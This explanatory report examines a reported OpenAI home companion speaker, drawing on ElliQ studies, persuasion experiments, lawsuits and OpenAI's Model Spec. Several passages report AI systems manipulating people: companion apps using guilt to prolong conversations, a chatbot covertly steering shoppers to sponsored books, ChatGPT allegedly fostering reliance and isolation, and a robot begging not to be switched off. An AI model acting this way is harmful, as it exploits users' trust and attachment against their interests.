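Intuition Robotics' ElliQ, a lamp-like robot for older adults, is the existing product closest to what Bloomberg described. It talks to its owners about 30 times a day (Small, 2026, *‘She Makes Me Laugh’*), and government programmes give it away.

ElliQ's best-known result is a 95% reduction in loneliness. ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reported that the figure comes from a pilot with more than 800 people, which New York State's Office for the Aging ran with Intuition Robotics. The state supplied the robots, and the published accounts mention no control group.

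The phrase is probably a misreading. In *The Results Are In*, Intuition Robotics describes its own survey of people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Of the 278 users it invited, 173 answered, and 95.9% of those said ElliQ had reduced their loneliness. That figure would include people who felt only slightly less lonely, so it doesn't measure how much their loneliness fell. The 105 who didn't answer may have liked the robot less. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, a design study with 28 older adults, cites earlier research in which 80% of 173 ElliQ users agreed that they felt less lonely. Both figures may come from the same answers, with the 80% based on a stricter definition of agreement.

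The main academic paper, *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, lists both outside researchers and the company's chief executive, Dor Skuler, as authors. Another author, Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told The Robot Report that the next step should be a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else". Researchers had already registered one, according to Veeva's *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults*. They planned to give ElliQ to some older people who lived alone at Baycrest, a care centre in Toronto, and at an American partner, while others waited. No results seem to have appeared.

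Evidence on other robots is mixed. In a 2008 trial in nursing homes, Marian Banks and colleagues found that weekly visits from a real dog or Sony's robot dog Aibo reduced loneliness compared with no visits. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved more in the 30 who had a care robot than in the 30 who didn't. The same review found that improvements with Hyodol, another care robot, were too small to rule out chance.

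ElliQ's unprompted remarks help make it good company, but in earlier research that the 28-person design study cites, some users found them surprising, annoying or patronising. Those users had at least agreed to live with a talkative robot, which a busy person's spouse may not have done.

### Does a body make people more trusting?

People easily see moving objects as alive. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as living beings. A doughnut-shaped speaker that turns towards its owner could also seem alive, even without a face. In a small 2025 study by Apple researchers, people found a robotic lamp more engaging when it moved expressively, particularly during social tasks.

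A physical body can also make people more compliant. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues at Yale had a robot ask people to put books in the bin. People were more likely to do it when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on live video. Jamy Li reviewed 33 such experiments in 2015 and found that robots were generally more persuasive in person than on a screen.

At Georgia Tech in 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues filled a corridor with artificial smoke and had a robot guide people away from the exit they had come in by. All 26 followed it, though half had just watched it navigate badly. The result may not carry over to everyday decisions such as what to have for dinner, when people have many more sources of advice than a frightened person in smoke.

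In an experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen, Aike Horstmann and colleagues asked people to switch off a small humanoid robot, which in some cases begged them not to. Of the 43 people who heard it beg, 13 left it on. OpenAI is unlikely to make its speaker beg, but even a small droop as it powers down might make owners slower to turn off its camera.

These experiments mostly lasted under an hour and used robots with heads or arms. Nobody seems to have compared a moving speaker with a still one in people's homes over several months, though OpenAI could do so before launch.

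### When the adviser also takes the payment

If the camera shows that the owner has been up past midnight all week, the speaker could suggest an earlier bedtime, as in the example OpenAI's executives gave staff. That advice is free to follow and earns OpenAI nothing. The speaker could also suggest a $90 weighted blanket and offer to order it, which would earn OpenAI $2.70 at a 3% commission. The blanket might help, but the owner hears only one suggestion, whereas a shopping page shows a dozen rival blankets and labels the adverts.

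No report indicates that OpenAI plans to steer owners this way. When it introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said shops would pay a fee but results would be unsponsored and ranked by relevance. It later promised that adverts wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI applies both promises to the speaker and keeps them, most of the problem disappears. But outsiders would find a breach hard to detect, because every owner would hear different advice.

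There is only weak evidence that a device can use private information to talk its owner into anything, though this is often critics' main worry. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested the political persuasiveness of 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: tailoring arguments to the person mattered little compared with how developers had trained the model and which rhetorical strategy it used.

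However, in a 2025 experiment with 900 people, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters only when it knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics. Both experiments used much less information than a camera and an inbox would provide, so neither shows how persuasive the speaker could be.

Akbulut and colleagues ran a longer test at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people sought relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Personalisation changed how people sought advice and shared information. But how close they felt to the AI depended more on repeated conversations than on how much it knew about them. A speaker that its owner talks to every morning might therefore gain influence even if it has no access to the owner's email.

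Shopping is a better test than politics, because few people have firm views about everyday products such as blankets. In 2026 Salvi and other colleagues secretly designated a fifth of an ebook catalogue as sponsored and had about 2,000 people choose a book from it. Sponsored books were chosen by 22% of people using an ordinary search page and 61% of those using a chatbot that promoted the books in conversation. Most people didn't notice the chatbot's steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no significant difference. This is strong evidence for the concern about the speaker, although people might resist more if they were spending $90 of their own money.

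Attachment adds to the conflict because OpenAI could earn more from an owner who keeps talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used guilt or other emotional pressure when users said goodbye. The tactics kept people talking longer. If OpenAI charged a flat subscription, it would have a financial reason to avoid these tactics, because each extra minute of voice costs it money. Income from adverts and commissions would weaken that reason.

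### The lawsuits and OpenAI's rules

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his reliance on it and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits followed that November.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Their central claim, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific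 protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

These are allegations, and it is very hard to establish why a particular person died. But some of OpenAI's own statements make the general concern credible. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the kind a companion invites. That October it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, more than a million of some 800 million people at the time, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, or that they would have been better off without it.

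OpenAI publishes rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In a version from October 2025, it instructed them to support people's ties to others and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, human agency and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). These are sensible rules for a companion, but they state what OpenAI intends, while the lawsuits concern what ChatGPT allegedly did. They also mainly cover what a model says. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any rules for how a device should move or how often it may start a conversation with someone who lives alone.

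### Who could gain the most

A device has much less human contact to displace if its user speaks to nobody on most days. Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old retired administrative assistant in Maryland, told AARP in *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* that since getting ElliQ she has exercised more, remembered her ten medications and met new people. One satisfied user's account proves little about the average user, but these are large improvements for her, and a trial that measured only loneliness would miss most of them.

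Some controlled evidence supports unprompted help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, at several universities. Compared with the control group, Flourish users became less lonely over time and felt a stronger sense of belonging. The gains were very small, but they were measured across everyone assigned to the app, including people who hardly opened it.

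Disabled people may benefit most from the speaker's ordinary functions. In 2018 Alisha Pradhan and colleagues studied 346 reviews of Amazon's Echo that mentioned disabled users and interviewed 16 people with visual impairments. Many valued being able to do things without help, such as turning on a light, and some used the Echo to practise their speech. With a camera, a blind owner could hold up two tins and ask which is the soup, as people already do with phone apps, and someone with a tremor wouldn't have to unlock a phone first. A voice model that waits through pauses could also suit people who speak slowly after a stroke, if it understands them.

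For these owners, a warm personality could do enough good to justify some attachment to the speaker. But other people may treat the speaker as a reason to visit less. Participants in London and Osaka raised this worry about a companion robot in one of the studies in the scoping review. Someone who sees in an app that their grandfather has talked with the speaker all day may feel less need to call him.

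People who rely on a companion also have the most to lose when its maker changes it. In December 2024 the company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 robot for children, would probably stop working, leaving parents to explain this to their children. OpenAI is much less likely to close, but it replaces its models often. When it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored the model for subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o again six months later.
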